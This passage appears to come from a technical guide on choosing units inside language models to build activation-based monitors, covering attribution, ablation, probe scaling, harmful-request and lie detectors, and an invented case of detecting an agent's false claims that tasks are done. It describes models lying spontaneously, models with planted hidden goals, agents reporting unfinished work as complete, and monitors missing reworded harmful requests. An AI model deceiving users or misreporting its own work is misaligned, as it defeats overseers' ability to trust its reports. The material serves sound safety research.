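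The third term, $e$, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is zero for steering, which adds the same amount on every prompt, but it can be nonzero for ablation, which removes more where a feature is more active. Suppose an activation $x$ is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. The fitted line has a slope of ½, and ablation removes 1 on average, so the probe predicts a change of −½. The gradient is 0 where $x = 0$ and 1 where $x = 2$. Multiplying each gradient by its edit gives 0 and −2, so the average attribution is −1.

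In this last example, the probe's estimate is correct. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −½, and attribution overstates this change by a factor of two. The formula explains why the two estimates differ, but only real interventions can show which is more accurate.

Guo and colleagues tested such interventions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. For very small steering edits, attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the probe's slopes were typically more than 100 times too large. Attribution still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when the edit was as large as the feature's maximum observed activation. At five times that strength, most measured effects differed from the attribution estimate by more than half the size of the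 estimate.

When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient-based estimate correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in only 17–35%. This is below chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicted no change for every feature that was inactive at the last token. A probe that read every token would avoid many of these failures, although such probes still overstated the effects in a separate analysis.

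One prompt shows how this can change a ranking. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates those results but doesn't add evidence for them.

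The researchers also tested which method best identified the candidate with the largest steering effect, steering each feature by an amount equal to its maximum activation. Attribution ranked that candidate first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the statistical method that had selected the candidates and 1 for the size of the probe's slope. Attribution was much more accurate than the other two, but it missed the most effective feature nearly half the time.

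### When the gradient is misleading

Attribution is inaccurate when the output doesn't change linearly with a feature's activity. Suppose the probability of a refusal is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the feature's activity, with a mean of 0 and a current value of 6. Setting the feature to its mean would reduce the probability from 99.8% to 50% and raise the log-loss by 0.69. But the log-loss is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of only −0.0025, so the attribution is 0.015, about 47 times too small. Researchers call such a gradient saturated.

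The ranking becomes unreliable when some features affect the output through a saturated part of the network and others don't. Saturation shrinks the attributions of the first group, so a feature on which the decision depends can rank below one that makes little difference. If every feature affected the output through the same flat curve, all the attributions would shrink together and the ranking would stay the same.

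Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the feature's mean and its actual value. In this example, averaging the gradients at 1, 3 and 5 gives an estimate of 0.65, close to the true 0.69. However, each feature needs its own series of backward passes.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how large such errors are in real models when a researcher patches an activation, replacing it with its value on a slightly different prompt. The attribution formula then uses this value in place of the average. Most of the tests were on attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. Recalling facts was the hardest task, with errors of at least 42% in all five models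 tested on it.

The next term in the approximation accounts for most of the error when edits are small enough. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place, this term is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

$H$ covers everything between the edited activation and the output. Zhang and Wang found that correcting only for the curvature at the edited neuron made the estimates worse, because most of it came from later parts of the network.

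Adding the full term takes one more backward pass per component. This reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in one task, but only from 53% to 50% when Llama-3.1-8B recalled facts. In a small Pythia model, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while splitting the edit into five steps lowered the error to 18%. One correction may not be enough. In the saturated example, it raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.06, because the curve at 6 is nearly straight and nearly flat.

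Estimates that are accurate on average can still miss an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to find estimates that need checking. On the Pythia model, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40% of everything tested, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. The cutoff is still useful if the alternative is to check every component.

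### When other units take over

Ablation avoids errors in the gradient, but it can miss redundant units, as it does in brains. Suppose the strength of a refusal equals the higher of two units' activities, which are 3 and 2. Removing the more active unit reduces the refusal from 3 to 2. Removing only the other has no effect, and its gradient and attribution are zero. Removing both reduces the refusal by 3, although their separate effects add up to only 1.

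In a well-studied example, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Eight other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over. Removing these eight along with the original three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all eleven heads' individual effects.

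They prove that, while the rest of the network is intact, a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant unit, so no ranking based on these measurements can distinguish the two. They instead measure each unit's ablation effect before and after removing the main units, and rank units by how much the effect grows. In the example with activities of 3 and 2, the weaker unit's effect rises from 0 to 2 after the stronger one is removed.

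This method separated the eight known backups from GPT-2's other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. The best ranking based only on the intact network reached 0.67, and ordinary single ablation reached 0.60. Comparing gradient-based estimates before and after the removal worked about as well as comparing ablations. But the method requires knowing in advance which main units to remove. When the researchers instead removed groups of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

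Removing a unit completely gives only one measurement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single measurement can't distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to changes in its input. Reducing the unit's activity by several different amounts could distinguish them.

### When an edit creates an unnatural state

An intervention can also have an effect that the unit never has on ordinary text. In real requests, a "real currency" feature is probably active only when a "money" feature is active too. Ablating only "money" can leave "real currency" active without it, a state that no real request produces, and later layers may respond in unusual ways.

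Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within the unit circle, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They found that several common interventions in real models, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, also moved activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses, especially when the output then changes as the researcher expected.

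In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could detect such false successes. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of how far edited activations are from normal ones failed to detect the misleading edits. Their AUROCs were only 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading edits tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

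A better check was to rerun the edited model while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have on natural text. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. The check identified the false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

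Detectable false successes seem to be rare in ordinary models, making up at most 0.8% of successful interventions in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained a direction to change the answer on a grammar task, but barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of the resulting successes depended on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen describe these only as candidate false successes, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The risk of false successes is probably greatest when a researcher optimizes an edit to produce a particular result. Ablating a feature at its normal strength gives much less opportunity for them.

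### Effects that change with the context

A unit may affect the output differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same SAE features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B. They recorded how each ablation changed the model's scores for every possible next token, then tested whether a feature's effects pointed in a consistent direction.

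Very few of the features had effects in one consistent direction. Of 239 features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word, following an invented rule or translating, only 3 did, and 159 fitted none of the patterns that the researchers tested for. Consistent effects were also rare in a second group, where they seemed more likely because the features helped to encode which country a city is in. In three kinds of SAE, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 of these features had effects in a single direction. More had effects that varied along a few directions, but they were a minority in every SAE.

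The variation makes sense for a feature that helps with copying. Its role stays the same, but it must promote whichever word is being copied, such as "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

Such features can still be important. Hoang and colleagues chose nine features that were active throughout a task in which the model had to find a clue in a list of words and give the matching label. On examples the model had answered correctly, removing the nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

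A feature can be useful to monitor even if its effect on the vocabulary varies between contexts. For example, it might lead the model to refuse with "Sorry" in one context and "I can't" in another. A builder should therefore measure each feature's effect on the outcome that the monitor is meant to predict, such as whether the model refuses.

Even then, an average over many prompts can hide differences between them. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John but was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. It also describes a steering direction that smoothly increased the desired answer on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples. Similarly, a unit whose ablation lowers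 refusals of counterfeiting requests by 10 percentage points on average might lower them by 50 points for a fifth of the requests and have no effect on the rest.

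## Do decision-relevant units make better alarms?

An alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend only on its unit's activations in harmful and harmless cases. Cutting every connection leading out of the unit would change neither rate, so choosing units to monitor by their effect on the output needs some further justification.

### Causes and by-products

The main reason to monitor decision-relevant units is that the examples used to build a monitor never cover every request it will have to classify. A unit that responds to the word "stage" can separate stage-money requests from counterfeiting requests in the training examples as well as one that responds when the user wants notes that will pass as real. But if the model refuses counterfeiting requests and helps with stage money regardless of wording, something inside it must differ between the two in every wording. The units that produce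 the refusals are a sensible place to look for that difference.

Causal units are also more closely tied to what the model is about to do. A unit that tracks the topic of banknotes may activate equally whether the model is about to give instructions or decline.

A model can reach the same reply by different routes, which weakens the argument about wording. Krug and colleagues found that a neuron could predict a monkey's choice for one version of a stimulus but not for another. Very few of the SAE features that Hoang and colleagues ablated had consistent effects across contexts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports SAE features that detected a concept robustly but had brittle effects when ablated, so a unit's effect can be less stable than its ability to separate cases.

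The case against requiring causal units is that a by-product of a decision can predict it better than any of its causes. Suppose a refusal depends equally on 100 units with independent noise. A monitor that summed ten of them would predict whether the model refuses an ambiguous request with an AUROC of only about 0.64. A unit in a later layer that records the total would predict the refusal perfectly, even if nothing else in the network uses its output. Similarly, the monkeys that Katz and colleagues tested did not need the LIP neurons that best predicted their choices.

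### The request or the model's decision

Whether a by-product of the model's decision makes a good alarm depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. A request for help with counterfeiting is harmful whether or not the model helps, so a monitor for such requests should detect a property of the request. A lie detector, by contrast, has to detect something about the model's own behavior, because the model can answer the same question honestly or dishonestly.

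The table shows what would happen if someone used two idealized units to detect harmful requests.

| Case | Unit that tracks harm in the request | Unit that drives refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, model refuses | Alarm | Alarm |
| Harmful request, model helps | Alarm | No alarm |
| Harmless request, model refuses | No alarm | False alarm |
| Harmless request, model helps | No alarm | No alarm |

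The alarm matters most when the model helps with a harmful request, but the unit that drives refusals is inactive then, so an alarm based on it would make the same mistakes as the model. That unit would be ideal for predicting whether the model will refuse, as would any by-product of the refusal.

### Why many public tests are too easy

A builder can't compare ways of choosing units if every choice passes the test. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* runs a classifier on 14 public safety datasets, using only which words and word pairs a text contains. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, so in some datasets the words alone were enough to predict the label. On seven of the 14, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 after training on only 32 examples.

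The researchers therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labels. In one, each pair shows the same content twice, once with a policy clause that it violates and once with a clause that it doesn't. A probe that only measures how harmful the content is would score no better than chance on these pairs. In two other datasets, both requests in a pair have the same surrounding text and end with the same refusal. A unit that only responds to the refusal can't separate them, so these pairs test whether a unit detects harm in the request itself.

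Even minimal pairs can contain words that hint at which request is harmful. As Claude wrote pairs of harmful and harmless requests, software tracked words that kept appearing in only one kind of request and had later pairs use them in the other. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377. This imbalance is small among more than half a million pairs, but it would still give a unit that responds to "never" a slight advantage unrelated to harm.

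The researchers measured a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. On pairs of true and false factual statements, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. With $N$ for the number of parameters in billions and $D$ for the number of labels, they fitted

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}, \qquad E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

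The first formula gives the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of that size. The second starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls towards that floor as labels accumulate. It gives these errors:

| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at most. In separate fits for each model, the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway from chance to its floor, while the largest needed 240. A poor result on a hard test may therefore come from having too few labels or a small model, rather than from choosing the wrong units.

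A probe with an error of 0.056 can also miss many positive cases at a working threshold. If the scores in each group were Gaussian with equal variance, the probe would catch about 73% of positive cases at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 47% at 1%.

### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A monitor can rank requests roughly correctly and still be unusable. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, such as a request to deploy malware and one to analyze it for an authorized investigation. The probes used the difference of means between 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests and kept it fixed.

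On a broad test, the probes for five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 matched pairs, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their thresholds, the probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. A common test for excessive caution, which uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, would not have revealed the problem, because the probes flagged at most 1.2% of those prompts.

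Within matched pairs, the harmful request scored higher 83–93% of the time, but a single threshold may still fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a request about deploying malware scores 0.9 and one about analyzing it scores 0.8, while requests about shoplifting and preventing it score 0.6 and 0.5. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the shoplifting request also flags the malware analysis request. Even with new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the average error across harmful and harmless requests was still 23–33%.

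More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad examples erred in the other direction, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Better training examples helped much more. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen, so the activations contained the distinction. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.955 after similar training, which suggests that many of the labels could be predicted from wording in these pairs too.

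Schwarz also tried two methods that correct for how units vary together, as the best linear weights do. They were fitted on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories, with no matched pairs, and reached 0.943 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. Thresholds from the same collection caught 87–97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13–26% of the legitimate ones. On three other sets of pairs, they caught 56–91% of the harmful requests. The training data and the weighting changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

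Some false alarms come from how a monitor combines token scores. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes often flagged harmless expert discussions of biology because a few technical terms scored highly. To reduce the effect of a single spike, they averaged scores over 16-token windows and trained the probe on the eight highest-scoring windows together. But neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight can still fall within a passage of only 23 tokens. The eight windows can also contain isolated spikes far apart in the text, so the researchers added a penalty for uneven scores on harmless training texts.

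The new method did not search for causal units, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it raised the hit rate by 35.55% over a strong earlier probe. AUROC rose only from 97.4% to about 98.2%, so a builder who looked at AUROC alone would have missed most of the benefit.

### Lies that the prompt did not ask for

Lies are a better test of monitoring the model's own decisions, but researchers usually obtain them by telling a model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compares these instructed lies with spontaneous ones in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes read the middle layer at the end of each reply. The researchers calculated how often the probes scored a deceptive reply above a truthful one to the same prompt, so 0.5 is again chance.

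The detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies. At the threshold used, it flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Training the probe on the model's own replies, instead of replies from a fixed dataset, didn't close the gap between instructed and spontaneous lies.

The researchers caution that the missed lies are subtle, and their examples support this. In one, a model reports on a refugee shelter's food deliveries, which contained only 60% of the promised supplies. The "deceptive" reply states that the program is meeting 82% of its commitments, but then discloses that the last delivery was 40% short. The detector scored this reply slightly lower than the truthful one. A monitor may miss such a case because it fails to detect deception, or because the reply may not be very deceptive.

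A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous lies reached an AUROC of 0.98 on other spontaneous lies and did almost perfectly on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies did worse on the spontaneous lies. So a detector can miss spontaneous lies even when the activations contain enough information to catch them.

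Timing also makes a large difference. When the probes for spontaneous lies were applied to the prompt instead of the reply, their AUROC was only 0.60. The decision to lie may not have formed yet, or the probes may have failed to detect it. In either case, this kind of monitor has to run while the model generates its reply, and a search for causal units in the prompt could come too early.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) varies the training data more, training probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, most of them not written by the monitored model. One test used models trained to have a hidden goal and compared lies that served the goal with honest answers to control questions. Across seven such models, simple linear probes had median scores of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, where 1 is perfect. The test included only lies for which the model's written reasoning revealed the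 goal, so it is weaker evidence about other lies.

### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A monitor of harmful requests is most useful if it catches requests that the model fails to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether monitors that read activations do this. They describe a monitor's score for a request $x$ as a mixture,

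$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is a judgment of how harmful the request is, $P$ rises with the model's tendency to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. They call a monitor faithful to the extent that $J$ dominates the score. A faithful monitor can still be inaccurate. The term only means that the score reflects the request more than the model's plan for answering it.

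The difficulty is that models usually refuse harmful requests, so $J$ and $P$ rise together. Mishra and colleagues separated them by using prompts on which two models disagree. Suppose model A refuses only prompt 1 and model B refuses only prompt 2. If both models' monitors give prompt 1 the higher score, A's monitor predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 1, and B's monitor predicts B's with an AUROC of 0. If each monitor instead gives the higher score to the prompt that its own model refuses, both AUROCs are 1. The researchers add the two AUROCs and subtract 1:

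$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

The result is 0 if the score is the same for every model and positive if each model's score follows that model's decisions.

One test of $\Pi$ used Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Its median $\Pi$ was 0.04 when it read the last token of the request and 0.23 when it read the last token before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal gave 0.45. Latent Guard was therefore mostly faithful at the end of the request, but followed the model's decision just before the reply.

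The researchers compared detection on 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. They set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives medians over 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
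| Linear probe, end of the request | 32% |
| Text classifier with the same training examples as the linear probe | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

At the end of the request, the linear probe did no better than the model's refusals or a classifier that saw only the text. Latent Guard did better just before the reply, with a median gain over refusals of 7.4 percentage points. (The difference between the medians in the table is larger because the researchers calculated the gain for each model before taking the median.)

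The same pattern held across 38 monitors. Every monitor with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 beat the model's refusals, by 4 to 10 points. None with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less had a median gain above 3 points, and no monitor had a $\Pi$ between those values. This suggests that units close to the decision are better to monitor, though much of the gain may come from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched the replies for standard phrases, so they missed refusals that were worded differently. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitized or unrecognized refusals.

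Latent Guard can give different results at the end of a request and just before the reply. One harmless prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the request but not just before the reply, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused the same prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only just before the reply, so the monitor and the model were both wrong at that position.

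The pooled results also don't show where the model's decisions are least reliable. The models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests that came with a legitimate-sounding justification. Most of the monitors caught more, and the best monitor at the end of the request caught 26%. The models refused 65% of harmful requests with only superficial changes, such as slang or misspellings, and most monitors at the end of the request caught fewer. An alarm that reads the request may therefore help most where the model's own judgment fails, even if it does no better overall.

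Harmless prompts with alarming words were another exception. When thresholds were set on those prompts alone, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind beat the model's refusals by 47 to 57 points. But at that threshold, a linear probe applied at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of attempts to bypass a model's rules, while the models refused 4% of them.

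The study covers only simple monitors that read one token position, so all of them could have missed a judgment of harm that was spread across the request's tokens.

### Monitors that work in practice

The most successful monitors read many tokens and learn from hard examples. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on data that included harmless cybersecurity requests closely resembling harmful ones. Their best probe had an error comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily in this error because those are the most disruptive.

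A combined system used two thresholds on the probe's score. It used the probe's classification when the score was very low or very high, and the language model's classification for everything in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for protecting Claude models from misuse involving weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe screens every exchange between user and model. If it raises an alarm, a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. On production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It also used about 40 times less compute than a system that checked every exchange with a separate language model.

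Alfano and colleagues built a cyber-misuse probe that monitors both the request and the model's behavior. They divided long conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled the chunks separately. The score should rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. Probes trained on chunk labels located harm within a conversation better than probes trained with one label per conversation. The researchers also used separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, and the probe caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance.

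The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and raised false alarms on 5.44% of harmless test conversations, slightly more than the 5% the researchers had set the threshold for. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it learned from over a million labels that a language model produced by answering many questions about each chunk, while Kimi K3 made a single judgment. On isolated requests, the probe's advantage mostly disappeared. It caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

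These three monitors all learn weights for whole layers from labelled examples, rather than using units chosen for their effect on the output. Their success shows that an alarm can be useful without causal selection, but we don't know from these results whether causal selection would have improved them.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly compared an alarm built from causally selected units with one built from units selected for separation. Mishra and colleagues came closest when they built and tested four refusal directions at both token positions, including one modeled on the direction that Arditi and colleagues ablated to remove refusals. At the position just before the reply, the four directions caught 40–45% of harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard. But the researchers calculated the directions from differences in average activation, not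 from interventions, and measured how the directions related to the decision only by correlation, so a by-product of the decision could have produced the same results.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares features that predict a model's errors on multiple-choice questions with features selected by another method. The error-predicting features changed the model's preference between answers much more, but the study found no sign that they corrected wrong answers more often. Their larger effect may be because they were active more often: the median error-predicting feature was active 58% of the time, compared with about 0.13% for the other features. The study tested whether the features could correct errors, while Tiwari and colleagues measured how features changed answers and a probe's score. Neither compared the features as alarms.

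A fair comparison would give both alarms the same labelled examples, number of units and rule for combining tokens, and would set their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate. It should also include a probe that reads the whole layer, since either way of selecting units might discard useful information. If causal units keep their meaning, their alarm should lose less accuracy than the other alarm when the test requests are reworded. It would also have to detect harmful requests that the model answers, which an alarm that only tracks refusals would miss.

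## A worked selection, from candidate units to a tested alarm

Suppose a company runs an assistant that edits files, writes code and books meetings. Users complain that it sometimes tells them a task is done when it isn't, and the company wants a monitor to detect these false reports. The case and its numbers are invented, but any results attributed to a named work are real.

### The event and the action

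Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this event false success, meaning that an agent claims to have finished but the state of the system shows otherwise. This definition lets the company label conversations without interpreting the assistant's tone. If the assistant says it saved a report, a script checks whether the file exists. Honest failures, in which the assistant admits it couldn't save the report, count as negatives.

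*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. Others misreported what the agent had seen or gave a faulty technical explanation, and the company's monitor ignores these because a script can't easily check them.

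When the alarm goes off, the system holds the message back while a larger model compares it with the log. If the larger model finds a problem, the assistant has to finish the work or correct the message. This check is too slow and expensive to run on every conversation, and it can be wrong. None of the five judge models that Advani tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on customer-service conversations. But those were older models, and Yang and colleagues did much better on coding reports with GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim with the log.

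### An easy set and a set of minimal pairs

The easy set compares false successes with ordinary conversations. It shows whether a monitor would avoid false alarms on most traffic, but a unit can score well on it just by detecting difficult tasks, because those fail more often. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, although it can't tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. On 80,036 attempts, a similar predictor reached 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

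The minimal pairs therefore keep the task and the final message the same. The company takes a conversation that ends with "I've saved the report" and edits the last tool result to show that the save failed. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test small models that read an agent's log and the current screen and decide whether the agent should stop. When the log contained a claim of success, the models' own decisions barely distinguished real phone screens that showed success from those that showed failure, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61. Linear probes on the same models' activations reached 0.74 to 0.79. In two simpler settings the probes were perfect, but so was a classifier that read only the text, so those results provide little evidence about the value of activations.

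In an edited pair, the assistant wrote its message after a successful save, so its activations may differ from those in a false success that occurs without editing. The company therefore adds natural pairs by running the same task many times and matching a true claim of completion with a false one. It puts all runs of a task in the same set when it divides the data for choosing units, fitting the alarm, setting the threshold and final testing.

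### Scoring twelve candidates

The candidates are SAE features from a middle layer, because a late layer may mostly reflect what the agent said about its work. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found evidence for this in one 32-layer model. Copying layer 24's activations from one half of a pair to the other carried over more than 60% of the screen's effect on the decision, but only 25% of the effect of the log's claim. At layer 30, copying carried over 62% of the claim's effect.

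The company takes the four features with the highest activation on false successes, the four that best separate the minimal pairs, and the four with the largest attributions. Two features appear on both the second and third lists, which leaves ten. A search of the labels for "deception" adds an eleventh, and the twelfth is a feature that improved a trial probe when combined with others.

| Feature, named from its top examples | Activation | AUROC, easy set | AUROC, minimal pairs | Attribution |
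|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Task completed" | 9.2 | 0.93 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| "File names" | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| "Polite sign-off" | 6.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| "Long session" | 5.4 | 0.91 | 0.52 | +0.06 |
| "User in a hurry" | 3.9 | 0.64 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| "Amount of tool output" | 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "Wrap up" | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | +0.80 |
| "Error message" | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.30 |
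| "Empty result" | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| "Unfinished steps" | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.50 |
| "Result doesn't match request" | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| "Deception" | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Each activation is an average over the tokens from the last tool result to the end of the final message. Attribution estimates how much a feature raised the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the assistant would claim completion. It covers only the tokens before the final message, because a feature can't cause words the assistant has already written. The "task completed" feature fires mainly on the claim itself, so it has the highest activation but almost no attribution.

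Choosing features by their performance on the easy set would have worked poorly. The four best features on that set are the four with the highest activation, and none scores above 0.52 on the minimal pairs. Using a claim of completion as an alarm has the same problem in real agents. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that coding agents declared the work complete without naming any problem in 52% of failed steps, but also in 73% of successful ones.

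### Ablating the leading units

Attribution is only an estimate, so the company ablates the top two features from each ranking. It uses 500 held-out runs in which the task has failed and the assistant is about to write its final message. Without ablation, the assistant claims completion in 40% of them. The company treats positive and negative attributions separately so that their effects don't cancel.

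| Features set to their averages | Completion claims predicted from attribution | Completion claims measured |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Random pairs of features (average of 20) | 40% | 40% |
| Highest activation: "task completed", "file names" | 38% | 39% |
| Best separation: "result doesn't match request", "error message" | 47% | 46% |
| Most positive attribution: "wrap up", "user in a hurry" | 17% | 21% |
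| Most negative attribution: "unfinished steps", "error message" | 60% | 57% |

The predictions come from arithmetic on log-odds. A rate of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. Removing "wrap up" and "user in a hurry" should lower this by 1.20, to −1.61, or a rate of 17%. The measured drop is slightly smaller, perhaps because other features compensate.

The random pairs are about as active as the features under test, to keep the comparison fair. Individual random pairs give between 38% and 42%, so the 39% for the most active features is not evidence of an effect.

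Ablating "result doesn't match request" on its own leaves the rate at 40%, which doesn't disqualify it from the alarm.

### Fitting the alarm and fixing its threshold

The company starts with the feature that best separates the minimal pairs, then repeatedly adds whichever feature most improves the alarm on fresh tasks. The second feature is "error message". The third is "amount of tool output", which doesn't separate the pairs but helps because "result doesn't match request" also rises when there is a lot of output, and the alarm can now correct for that. The fourth is "task completed", which distinguishes false successes from honest failures, which the minimal pairs don't include.

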